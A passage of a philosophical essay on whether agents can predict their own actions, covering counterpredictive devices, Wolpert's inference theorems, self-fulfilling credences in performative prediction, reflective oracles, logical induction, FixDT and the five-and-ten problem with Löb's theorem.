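The argument proves that no world contains both a working counterpredictive device and a predictor that reveals a correct prediction to it. Yet each seems possible by itself, and philosophers disagree about whether their incompatibility needs further explanation.

Ismael compares a natural oracle to time travel. Such an oracle would carry information that settles the future into the past of a device designed to change that future. A time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather before his father's conception creates the same kind of loop. He must fail somehow, perhaps by slipping on a banana peel, and the universe would have to begin in a state that guarantees the accident. Ismael thinks it would be surprising if ordinary deterministic physics required such coincidences. On her view it doesn't, because natural oracles are impossible.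 A predictor inside the world can't obtain all the facts that determine the device's output, which include the prediction itself.

Dorst objects that the predictor could just guess. Suppose it has collected information about every particle in a Newtonian universe at some past time. It can't know that there are no others, but it assumes so and happens to be right. If it then calculates correctly and reveals the result to a working device, the prediction should be both right and wrong. So explaining why the predictor can't *know* the complete state of the world doesn't explain why it can't guess it.

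Dorst illustrates this with two academics, Avi and Trey. Avi has made an educated guess about the laws and the state of the universe at some past time. Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a counterpredictive device and then feed the result into the device. If he succeeds, her guess must be wrong, and revising it won't help. This is puzzling because her guess seems to be about things that were settled long ago, and it is unclear why Trey's plans for next week should prevent her from getting them right.

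Dorst answers with a Humean view of laws, on which the laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens. In the best-known version, due to David Lewis, they are the regularities in the system that best combines simplicity with information about the whole history of the universe. Dorst compares laws to a melody, which depends on notes that the musician hasn't played yet. If the device falsifies a prediction from Avi's supposed laws, that failure is part of the history that the true laws summarize, so the true laws must differ from hers. He sees no comparable explanation on a view where laws already exist and govern what happens.

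Dorst acknowledges that this solution works only if the future doesn't exist yet. Otherwise, the facts about all of history already exist, and Avi could guess them. But theories of time on which only the present exists, or on which the past and present exist but the future doesn't, are hard to reconcile with relativity. Dorst also grants that the impossibility doesn't strictly need an explanation, but he would prefer to have one, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true.

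A simpler way to make Avi's failure less mysterious is to note that the past state she is guessing about also leads to her guess, Trey's calculation and the device's response. If her guess were correct, it would describe a past that leads Trey to feed in one prediction and the device to do the opposite. A correct calculation from that guess would predict what the device actually does, which isn't what Trey feeds in. So no lawful history contains a correct guess, a correct calculation and a working device that receives the result. Her guess can therefore fail without any later event affecting it, whether laws govern history or summarize it.

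### Predicting and interfering

Syrakos thinks that most contributors to this debate look for the explanation in the wrong place. He imagines a row of five dominoes about to topple one after another, with two slots for a heavy block next to the last domino. A block in the near slot props up the last domino, while a block in the far slot lets it fall. Someone must predict what the last domino will do, but she has to announce "it will fall" by putting the block in the near slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the far slot. Whatever she announces will be false, even though she understands the setup perfectly.

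If we leave out any mention of prediction, her instructions are to use the block to prop up a domino that falls, or to move the block out of the way of a domino that stays standing. Neither is physically possible. Syrakos therefore concludes that the paradox shows only that you can't predict something while acting to refute your own prediction, and that we learn nothing new from it about determinism.

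He shows where the calculation would break down if the predictor were part of the system. Suppose the dominoes are in a sealed room with a computer that simulates everything in the room, including itself, and moves the block with a mechanical arm. The simulation proceeds normally until it reaches the moment when the arm moves. To work out where the arm will put the block, the computer needs its own prediction about the last domino, which it hasn't made yet. If it provisionally assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the arm will put the block in the near slot and that the domino will stand. If it starts again with that result, it calculates that the domino will fall, and it never settles on an answer.

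Syrakos is right that determinism survives, and Rummens and Cuypers agree. But part of his diagnosis doesn't apply to Ruth. He emphasizes that the meaning of a block in a slot is just a convention, so if we swapped the labels on the slots, every announcement would be true. Ruth can't swap the labels on her beliefs. Her belief that she will raise her hand is about her raising her hand, whatever effect it has on her arm. Syrakos accepts that a defiant person differs from the dominoes in this respect, because she responds to what a prediction means, whatever language it comes in.

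### The halting problem and Wolpert's theorem

Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem has a similar structure. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run forever. Suppose a program T could always determine which, given the text of any program and an input. We could then write a new program that takes a program's text and uses T to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The new program runs forever if T outputs "stops", and stops if T outputs "runs forever". If we give the new program its own text, T's output is wrong, so T can't exist.

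The proof assumes idealized computers with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a method that works for *every* program. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács reports and accepts Victor Gijsbers's argument that the paradox of predictability follows from Turing's theorem, so its source is logical rather than physical. Syrakos objects that the theorem concerns what a program will do over an unlimited time. We can always find out what a program will do in its first trillion steps by carrying them out, and Ruth's question also covers a limited time, since she wants to know what will happen this afternoon.

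A version of the proof does work with a deadline, however. Suppose a program Q takes at most a minute to predict what any program will output within an hour. We can write a program that runs Q on its own code and then outputs the opposite of Q's prediction, which takes only slightly more than a minute. Q's prediction about this program is wrong, although anyone can learn the right answer by running the program. The program works like the counterpredictive device, except that it calculates the prediction itself, so nobody has to reveal it. Michael Scriven had already described a person or machine like this in 1965.

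Popper's remaining argument from 1950 also used a result from logic, Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper argued that a computer therefore couldn't predict whether it would be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own future information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build the computer to respond to all such questions with an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict.

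Ismael connects the paradox to self-reference with a simpler question, put to a machine: "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" Whether the machine displays "yes" or "no", its answer is wrong. In 2008, the physicist David Wolpert proved general theorems about this kind of limit. He considers all the possible histories of a world and defines an inference device by its setup, which includes the question it receives, and its yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device answers "yes" when the quantity has that value and "no" when it doesn't.

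No device can infer its own answer in this sense. To test whether its answer is "no", it would need a setup in which it answers "yes" exactly when it answers "no". Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If they could, we could set up the first to match the second's answer and the second to give the opposite of the first's. Some possible history would contain both setups, and in it the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

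These theorems don't assume determinism or any limit on computing power, and they apply to observation and memory as well as prediction. But they require a device that can answer every question about the relevant quantity without error. A device can fail to infer its own answers and still be right about almost everything else.

Some questions about a machine's own answer are also very easy. If you ask it, "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is correct. Ismael thinks deciding is like answering this question. When Ruth asks herself what she will decide, any decision she makes is the right answer, so evidence doesn't force one answer on her and she can choose the one whose effects she prefers. She can find out what she will do this way, but only by deciding.

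### Sealed predictions and cooperative agents

A sealed prediction is one that the predicted system never learns. The table lists what each result implies for sealed predictions and for agents who do not want to defy predictions about themselves.

| Obstacle | Does it exclude sealed predictions? | Does it exclude predictions about agents with no wish to defy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | Only complete predictions of complicated systems from within | Same as for sealed predictions |
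| Light cones and unknown forces | Only predictions that the available data entail | Same as for sealed predictions |
| Counterpredictive device | No, unless the device can calculate the prediction itself | No |
| Halting problem | A method that works for every program, even if nobody announces its results | No, a method may work for all such agents |
| Wolpert's theorem | Only for some questions about the answers of inference devices | Same as for sealed predictions, since defiance plays no role |

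These results concern complete models, data that entail the outcome, and yes-or-no answers that are always right, so they don't rule out a credence short of certainty. Ruth could still be 90% confident that she will raise her hand, though whether that credence would stay correct once she held it is a separate question.

Takács makes a much stronger claim, that it is "objectively impossible" for a physical agent to predict itself. Her argument assumes a predictor that is right about every event, then derives a contradiction from a device that does the opposite of the prediction. This refutes the assumption, but it doesn't show that an agent can never correctly predict any of its own actions. Takács also presents the argument as a refutation of "scientific determinism", which she defines to include predictability. The argument doesn't refute determinism in the sense that the laws and the past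 fix what happens.

She does identify a real difficulty for Ruth. Rummens and Cuypers mostly discuss a predictor that is separate from the system it predicts, and such a predictor can withhold its prediction from that system. When a system predicts itself, it is hard to see how anyone could keep the prediction from it. Takács adds, following Popper, that two systems effectively become one as soon as the prediction influences the system it is about.

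But a single person can have parts that don't influence each other much. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe Pippa, who works in Michigan and is deciding whether to take a job in Hong Kong. Her friend Janet watches her gather information and thinks that Pippa will obviously stay. During a tea break, Pippa thinks so too, for the same reasons. She then resumes deliberating and decides to stay. Her prediction was correct because the part of her mind that made it had no effect on the part that was weighing the jobs.

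A prediction can come true even if it reaches the deliberating part. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. He sees no good reason not to help, so he helps. He might have refused if he had learned that the predictor was trying to manipulate him. Most people defy predictions only under certain conditions like this. Ruth can therefore predict her own action if she keeps the prediction from affecting her choice, or if she would make the same choice after taking the prediction into account.

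## Can a probability for one's own action stay correct once it is held?

Ruth's credence about her hand is a state of the brain that moves the hand, so holding the credence may change what it is about. Suppose she settles on a credence p that she will raise her hand, and let f(p) be the probability that she raises it given that she holds that credence. Her credence is then correct if

p = f(p).

A number that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of f. If Ruth's expectations have no effect on her hand, f has the same value for every p, say 0.3, and that value is the only correct credence. If her expectations do affect her hand, there may be one correct credence, several, or none.

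In a deterministic world, f(p) is 0 or 1 relative to a complete microstate. Ruth doesn't know the microstate, so for her f(p) can lie between 0 and 1. It comes from the same sum over microstates as P(A|L,E), with the fact that she holds credence p added to her evidence.

### Contrary, defiant and compliant agents

Suppose Ruth is mildly contrary, so the more she expects to raise her hand, the less likely she is to do it. If her credence that she will raise it is p, she raises it with probability f(p) = 1 − p. If she is 90% confident, that probability is 0.1, so her credence is badly wrong. Her credence is correct only when it equals the probability that she raises her hand, so p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5.

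If Ruth is instead defiant, she raises her hand exactly when her credence p that she will raise it is below 0.5. The chance that she raises it is then 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no value of p is correct. She is a counterpredictive device that reacts to her own credences.

A compliant Ruth does whatever she expects to do. She raises her hand if her credence p that she will raise it is above 0.5, and keeps it down if p is below 0.5. Both 0 and 1 are correct credences, but 0.8 isn't, because holding it guarantees that she raises her hand. If she tosses a fair coin when p is exactly 0.5, 0.5 is also correct.

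The contrary and the defiant Ruth both react against their expectations, but only the contrary Ruth can hold a correct credence. This is because her behaviour changes gradually as p changes, whereas the defiant Ruth's jumps.

### Forecasts that the public can read

Economists met the same equation in studying published forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply by Grunberg and Modigliani. Their 1954 paper, *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may attract voters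 to the leader or to the underdog.

They answered that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the prediction. The proof for a single number is short, where f(p) is the probability that results from predicting p. At p = 0, f(p) can't be lower than p, since no probability is negative. At p = 1, it can't be higher than p. The difference f(p) − p therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, so if f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Simon's version uses a square with its rising diagonal drawn in. Any line drawn from the left side to the right without leaving the square or lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, and where it does, the prediction equals the outcome.

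Defiant Ruth's graph runs along the top of the square up to 0.5, then jumps to the bottom and stays there, so it never touches the diagonal. She would have a fixed point if she tossed a fair coin when her credence was exactly 0.5. In general, to have a fixed point, an agent with threshold t needs to act with probability t when its credence is exactly t. Letting the agent use any probability at the threshold fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal.

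Ignorance can also close the gap. Suppose Ruth knows she is defiant but doesn't know exactly where her threshold lies. She spreads her credence about the threshold evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and she learns nothing more about it from noticing p, her credence that she will raise her hand. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability that p is below the threshold, and hence that she raises her hand, is (0.6 − p)/0.2. Setting this equal to p gives p = 0.5. Given what she knows, 0.5 is a correct credence, although someone who knew her threshold could predict with certainty whether she will raise her hand.

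The 1954 theorem shows only that a correct prediction exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster has to know how the outcome responds to every possible prediction to find the correct one, including how far people will believe each prediction, and may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist in otherwise well-behaved economies under uncertainty, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

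Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, does provide a method for finding forecasts, and it works even when people's responses jump. The forecaster may randomize, and the standard of correctness is a set of tests. If x is what the forecaster knows about a case, p the forecast and y the outcome, then for every test c in the set, the average of

c(x,p) · (y − p)

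has to be close to zero. The methods learn from repeated cases, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

Suppose defiant Ruth faces the same choice every day, and each day a coin toss sets her credence that she will raise her hand at 0.49 or 0.51. She raises her hand on the 0.49 days and doesn't on the 0.51 days, so her average credence is 0.5 and she raises her hand half the time. Her error is close to zero on any test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike, but it is large on a test that separates them, because her hand always goes up on the 0.49 days. Randomized credences can therefore be correct on average even if none of them is a fixed point.

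### Correct credences and good predictions

A fixed point may also be a poor prediction. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The compliant Ruth who tosses a coin at 0.5 is an example. With credence 0.5, she is right about her chance of raising her hand but has no idea whether she will raise it. With credence 0 or 1, she would be equally correct and would also know what she will do.

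An agent that cares about accuracy may not end up at a fixed point. Forecasters are often rewarded by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts don't influence events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) contains a proof that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where forecasts do influence events and a prediction other than the only fixed point earns a better expected score.

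Suppose that when Ruth's credence that she will raise her hand is p, she raises it with probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, which increases with p but more slowly. The only fixed point, and so the only correct credence, is 0.5. If her penalty is the squared difference between her credence and the outcome (1 for a raised hand, 0 otherwise), her expected penalty at 0.5 is 0.25. If she is instead certain that she will raise her hand, she raises it with probability 0.9, and her expected penalty is 0.1. Certainty is incorrect because it exceeds the true probability, but it scores much better because it makes her more predictable. If Ruth cared only about her score, she would therefore choose certainty over the correct credence.

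### Machines that consult predictions about themselves

Computer scientists have built the idea of randomizing at the threshold into models of agents. The reflective oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues use to let an agent's hypotheses include the universe containing it, comes from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*. A program gives the oracle a machine M and a number p, and the oracle reports whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle. The rules are:

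- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if the probability is less than p, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the machine would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, which is the one case where the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all such questions at once.

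They use the oracle to define agents that follow CDT. Each agent asks the oracle which of its two actions has the better expected result, then takes that action. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs couldn't both predict each other perfectly and play their best response, because one of them would always do better by switching. With the oracle, both play heads with probability 0.5.

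With this solution, Ruth's world would no longer be deterministic in the ordinary sense. In the model of Fallenstein and colleagues, the laws of physics can include coin tosses and queries to the oracle, and the oracle's random answers determine what agents do in the contradictory cases. If a game has several Nash equilibria, the rules for oracles also don't determine which one the agents will play, because each equilibrium corresponds to a different reflective oracle.

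### A price that hovers at the threshold

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns a price to every sentence in a formal language and revises its prices day by day, without needing an uncomputable oracle. A sentence's price works like a probability. It is the cost of a hypothetical share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The defining requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

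Sentences can refer to their own prices. For each day n, take a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8." A price of 0.7 would make it true, and a price of 0.9 would make it false. This is the case of defiant Ruth with a threshold of 0.8, and no price equals the sentence's truth value. The prices of such sentences provably converge to 0.8 as n increases. If the price were below 0.7 on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying true sentences for less than 70 cents and collecting a dollar for each. If the price kept going above 0.9, a trader could profit by selling false sentences.

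*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, illustrates this with a brain scanner that can read your credences. A friend asks how probable it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will assign less than 80% to this very claim. If you become confident that the claim is true, your credence in it should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your credence in it should rise. As 10 a.m. approaches, your credence gets so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%, and you consider that outcome about 80% likely.

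The price is still not a fixed point on any given day. The sentence is true if the price is 0.799 and false if it is 0.801. The theory guarantees calibration over many days: if the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 0.8 converges, it converges to about 0.8. A trader who could buy whenever the price was 0.799 and sell whenever it was 0.801 would get rich. But the theory relies on continuity, as Simon's argument did, and allows only strategies that respond continuously to prices, so trades must change gradually across the threshold.

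The procedure also learns about its own prices, but only to limited precision. If it could predict that tomorrow's price for the paradoxical sentence would be above 0.8, it could infer that the sentence was false and should ignore that price. The theorem that it relies on its later judgments therefore gives it only approximate information about them. Something similar could let defiant Ruth hold a credence near 0.5, as long as she can't know its exact value. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the procedure doesn't make decisions.

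### Choosing by choosing a credence

Abram Demski's *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", uses self-fulfilling credences to make decisions. The agent starts with a map from probability distributions to probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. This map extends f to everything the agent has beliefs about. It represents what the agent thinks would happen if it held a given set of credences. The agent must adopt a fixed point of the map, and it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

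If compliant Ruth will win $10 by raising her hand, she can choose a credence of 0 or 1 (or perhaps 0.5) that she will raise it. She picks 1, and her hand goes up without a further decision because it responds to her credence. Demski applies the idea to a robot whose motor runs when the robot is sufficiently confident that it will run. Such an agent needs no separate list of actions, because an action is just a part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities, such as a motor or the troops a general commands.

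A fixed point is guaranteed to exist only if the map is continuous. Demski justifies this requirement by treating continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge, much like Ruth's uncertainty about her exact threshold.

The main difficulty is learning which credences are self-fulfilling. Suppose compliant Ruth gives a weight of 0.2 to her true f and 0.8 to the hypothesis that the probability of her raising her hand is half whatever credence she adopts. Under the halving hypothesis, only 0 is a fixed point, and the same is true of the weighted average of the two. She therefore becomes certain that she won't raise her hand, and she doesn't. Both hypotheses predicted this, so she learns nothing and never finds out that she could have won the $10.

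With equal weights she does better, because the average then has a second fixed point at 2/3. If she adopts that credence, she raises her hand every time. That outcome had probability 1 under the true f and only 1/3 under the halving hypothesis, so the true f gains weight. This works because 1 is an attractive fixed point of the true f, which means that credences near it produce behaviour even closer to it. With a repulsive fixed point, a credence slightly off it produces behaviour further away. Demski concludes that an agent may be able to learn the attractive points but probably not the repulsive ones.

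He thinks this could be seriously disappointing, because the points that attract the forecasts may be terrible. In his example, a news network publishes forecasts of bank runs, and each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. Honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the higher forecasts cause more runs. The network could reduce its figures by 10%, but viewers might work this out and add the 10% back.

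In a review published with the post, the reviewer asks what is so bad about using only attractive points, and sketches how an agent might learn what it controls. The agent sees two switches, one that responds to its expectations and one that behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If the controllable switch exaggerates the agent's expectations, so that a credence slightly above 0.5 produces a frequency well above it, the agent can learn from the record that it has control. If the switch pulls expectations back towards 0.5, there is only one fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose between. The reviewer also complains that Demski never spells out a version for repeated decisions, which any proof about learning would need.

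People's actions don't always depend on their expectations, either. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, an online essay, goes further than Demski and suggests that weakness of will is a failure of self-prediction, so an agent who models herself well enough should be free of it. A commenter objects that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. Suppose Ruth wants to get up early but will stay in bed with probability 0.95 whatever she expects. Her f is then constant, so her only correct credence that she will get up is 0.05. She can predict herself correctly, but she has no better fixed point to choose.

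### What does the law settle if several credences are correct?

If compliant Ruth knows a deterministic law L, she can infer from L and what she knows about her brain that she will raise her hand if she expects to and keep it down if she doesn't. This lets her find the fixed points, but not which one she will settle on. L and the exact microstate together determine that credence and what her hand will do.

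Suppose an onlooker calculates that 70% of the microstates compatible with Ruth's evidence lead her to settle on raising her hand. The onlooker should then have credence 0.7 that her hand will go up, and this credence is correct as long as Ruth doesn't adopt it. Even if she trusts the calculation completely, she can't simply adopt it, because 0.7 is above her threshold and holding that credence would make her hand certain to go up.

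An agent could try to calculate from the exact microstate which credence she will settle on. But her calculation would be one of the causes of that credence. If she calculates that she will raise her hand and believes the result, she will raise it. If she believes the opposite because of an arithmetic mistake, she will keep her hand down and be right again. Being right would therefore be no evidence that her physics was sound.

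Palacio-Vera finds a similar pattern in groups. In his model, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If everyone in the group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even if a correct private one isn't, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

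Some people conclude that reality outside the agent leaves such beliefs underdetermined. The online debate *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* concerns the view that beliefs such as "I am confident" are partly self-fulfilling, so a person who cares only about truth could adopt either the belief or its opposite. "I will go to the beach this evening" is supposed to be similar, since the agent's own actions determine whether it is true.

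The essay that opens the debate rejects this. Its author says that the belief about the beach is true if the person goes and false if she doesn't, just as "it will rain this evening" is true if it rains, because her actions are as much a part of reality as the rain. She can also be wrong, because a tsunami may close the beach, she may catch a cold, or she may not feel like going when evening comes. The author adds that people ordinarily believe they will go to the beach because they have decided to. The belief seems to create its own truth only if we assume that it comes before the decision.

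One commenter replies by citing *FixDT*, in which an agent chooses its action by choosing a belief, so the choice comes before the fact that makes the belief true. The author answers that the essay makes no claims about such agents. Another commenter compares the decision to a computation F and its outcome to the computation G = F + 10. If F yields 5, then G yields 15. G depends on F, even though it sounds odd to say that 15 depends on 5. In the same way, the truth about Ruth's evening can depend on her decision even if both were always going to turn out as they do. This commenter also warns against basing decisions on beliefs about those decisions, because doing so can lead to self-referential traps.

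The essay is right that if determinism holds, the world, which includes Ruth, settles whether she will go, and her belief is true or false in the usual way. But that doesn't show that her evidence settles what she should believe before she has made up her mind. The tsunami and the cold don't remove the problem either. Because of them, she may stay at home despite being certain that she will go, so f(1) is perhaps 0.95. If she would also go 5% of the time after expecting to stay at home, she still has two correct credences, now 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1, and nothing she knows apart from her own decision need favour either.

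She can still find out by deciding, as Ismael suggests, but she then learns her credence from her decision and not from the law.

### Act credences that move during deliberation

In 1990 the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled how a deliberating agent's credence could reach a fixed point. An agent starts with some credence about what she will do, calculates the expected value of her options, and shifts her credence towards the option that looks better. If her act is evidence about something that affects the payoffs, such as a prediction, the shift changes the expected values. She recalculates and shifts again until her credences stop moving, and the deliberation is then in equilibrium. Melissa Fusco's defence of CDT also relies on act credences that shift as the agent deliberates.

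Ahmed's *Psycho Insurance* is a good test of this model because the starting point can matter. Ruth may press a button or not, and a predictor she considers very reliable has already forecast what she will do. Pressing costs her $1 if the forecast was that she would press, and earns her $1 if it was that she wouldn't. Not pressing earns nothing. Before she learns the outcome, she may bet that the forecast was accurate, which wins her $0.50 if it was and costs her $1.50 if it wasn't. Since she trusts the predictor, she expects to take the bet. Her total payoffs are as follows.

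| | Forecast: she presses | Forecast: she doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

Let q be her credence that the forecast was "press". As she trusts the predictor, q is almost equal to her credence that she will press. Under CDT, pressing is worth −$0.50 whatever q is, while not pressing is worth

0.50 × (1 − q) − 1.50 × q = 0.50 − 2q dollars.

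Pressing therefore looks better if q is above 0.5, and not pressing looks better if q is below 0.5.

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz identifies three apparent equilibria. If Ruth is sure she will press, she expects to lose $0.50 but thinks not pressing would cost her $1.50, so she has no reason to change her mind. If she is sure she won't press, she expects to gain $0.50 and thinks pressing would lose her $0.50. The third equilibrium is complete indecision, with q = 0.5. Schwarz assumes that the predictor can foresee how her indecision will be resolved, so she thinks she is equally likely to gain or lose $0.50, and her expected payoff is $0. Choosing either option outright would be worth −$0.50, so she has no reason to do so.

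The bet creates this variety. Without it, pressing would be worth 1 − 2q dollars and not pressing would be worth nothing. The more Ruth expected to press, the worse pressing would look, and the only equilibrium would be indecision at 0.5. With the bet, she resembles compliant Ruth, because expecting either act makes that act look better.

Ahmed objects that if Ruth's credence that the predictor forecast "press" is above 0.5, CDT requires her to press and then take the bet, which guarantees a loss of $0.50. Schwarz asks whether this is her credence at the start of deliberation or at the end. A credence that starts at 0.7 may change as she deliberates. If she becomes convinced that she shouldn't press, she will also become convinced that she won't, and that the predictor foresaw this. Schwarz favours a version of CDT on which she should end up in the best equilibrium, so her final credence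 that she will press should be near 0 wherever it started. A more permissive version accepts any equilibrium, so she may apparently press and lose the money, which Schwarz counts against that version.

He also doubts that pressing is an equilibrium. Suppose Ruth is sure that she will press and that the predictor foresaw it. If she left the button alone anyway, she might well think the forecast had been wrong, and then she wouldn't bet on its accuracy. Her payoff would be $0 instead of −$1.50. That is better than the $0.50 loss she expects from pressing, so she would have a reason not to press.

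Skyrms's process doesn't by itself lead to the best equilibrium. If Ruth starts at q = 0.7 and expects to bet whatever she does, pressing is worth −$0.50 and not pressing −$0.90, so her credence moves towards pressing and stays there. If she starts at 0.4, not pressing is worth −$0.30, and her credence moves the other way. Schwarz's rule, like the second requirement of FixDT, therefore selects among the equilibria by how good they are.

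Schwarz accepts that evidence about the past can properly shape what an agent expects when she starts deliberating. If Ruth could work out a starting credence from the laws of nature and her knowledge of the past, that credence might determine whether she presses the button under Skyrms's process, but it would not affect what she should do under Schwarz's rule.

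## What goes wrong if an agent is certain of its action before it chooses?

Suppose Ruth knows the laws and the relevant past, finishes the deduction before she chooses, and becomes certain that she will raise her hand. Suppose also that this belief doesn't change what she does. She still has to choose, which means comparing raising her hand with keeping it down. So she needs a view about what would happen if she kept it down, even though she is certain she won't.

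Researchers who work on the theory of artificial agents study this difficulty using the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can end up taking the $5 without making any logical mistake.

### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant set up the problem with two short programs, an agent and a universe. The universe pays out whichever amount the agent takes. The agent has the source code of both programs, and it spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

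"if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Such a proof may exist because of how the agent's formal logic treats conditionals. In that logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. If the agent doesn't take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

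The argument also needs Löb's theorem, published in 1955, which concerns formal systems that can do arithmetic and can therefore express claims about their own proofs. One might expect such a system to be able to prove, for every sentence X, that if X is provable then X is true. According to the theorem, it can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. With □X for "X is provable", the theorem is

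□(□X → X) → □X.

Now let Z be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose Z is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of Z, provided it searches for long enough.
3. Z ranks the $5 above the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
4. The universe pays $5, which makes the first half of Z true.
5. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of Z is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
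6. So if Z is provable, Z is true. The agent can prove this itself, since lines 1 to 5 rely only on the source code of the two programs.
7. By Löb's theorem, Z is provable.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Lines 1 to 6 show only that Z would be self-fulfilling if it were provable. Compliant Ruth's belief that she will keep her hand down is self-fulfilling in a similar way. Line 7 uses Löb's theorem to turn "if Z is provable, Z is true" into a proof of Z, which commits the agent to the worse option.

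Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent goes wrong by treating Z as information about what it would get if it took the $10. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

### Which proof does the agent find first?

Line 2 is the weakest step. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online post, objects that "the agent proves Z" can mean either that a proof exists or that this agent's search finds one. A proof can exist without the search finding it, because a real search has a time limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so arguments of this type don't need an unlimited search, but they still depend on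 the details of the search.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) makes this dependence on search order explicit. Its agent looks for a payoff for each action and then takes the action with the higher one. To argue itself into taking the $5, the agent has to know that it would find a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0" before any proof that the $10 yields some other amount. If it could always establish this, it could also prove that it takes the $10, and its proof system would be inconsistent.

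In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the $5 because its program acts on proofs that favour the $5 and defaults to the $10. In the online discussion of their *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski agrees that the same reasoning would lead to the $10 if the program reversed these roles. He worries that people who build theorem provers don't usually think about how the search order might affect which theorems are true.

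An agent that searches for short proofs first does well in the simple case, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. Vladimir Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* why this method isn't reliable. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev had modelled with proof-searching agents.) Suppose the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The proof that the $10 bill is worth $10 becomes longer, because it has to follow the calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it doesn't depend on what happens if the agent takes the $10.

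The trouble comes from comparing options. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considers an agent that only needs a proof that its action achieves a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. This agent can't justify taking the $5, because if it did, "if I take the $5, I get at least $7" would be false, and a sound system doesn't prove falsehoods. But an agent that starts with the $10 as a fallback, and switches only if it can prove that the $5 is better, is vulnerable again. It has to evaluate taking the $10, and if it then rejects the $10, every sentence beginning "if I take the $10" is true.

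### Dividing by zero

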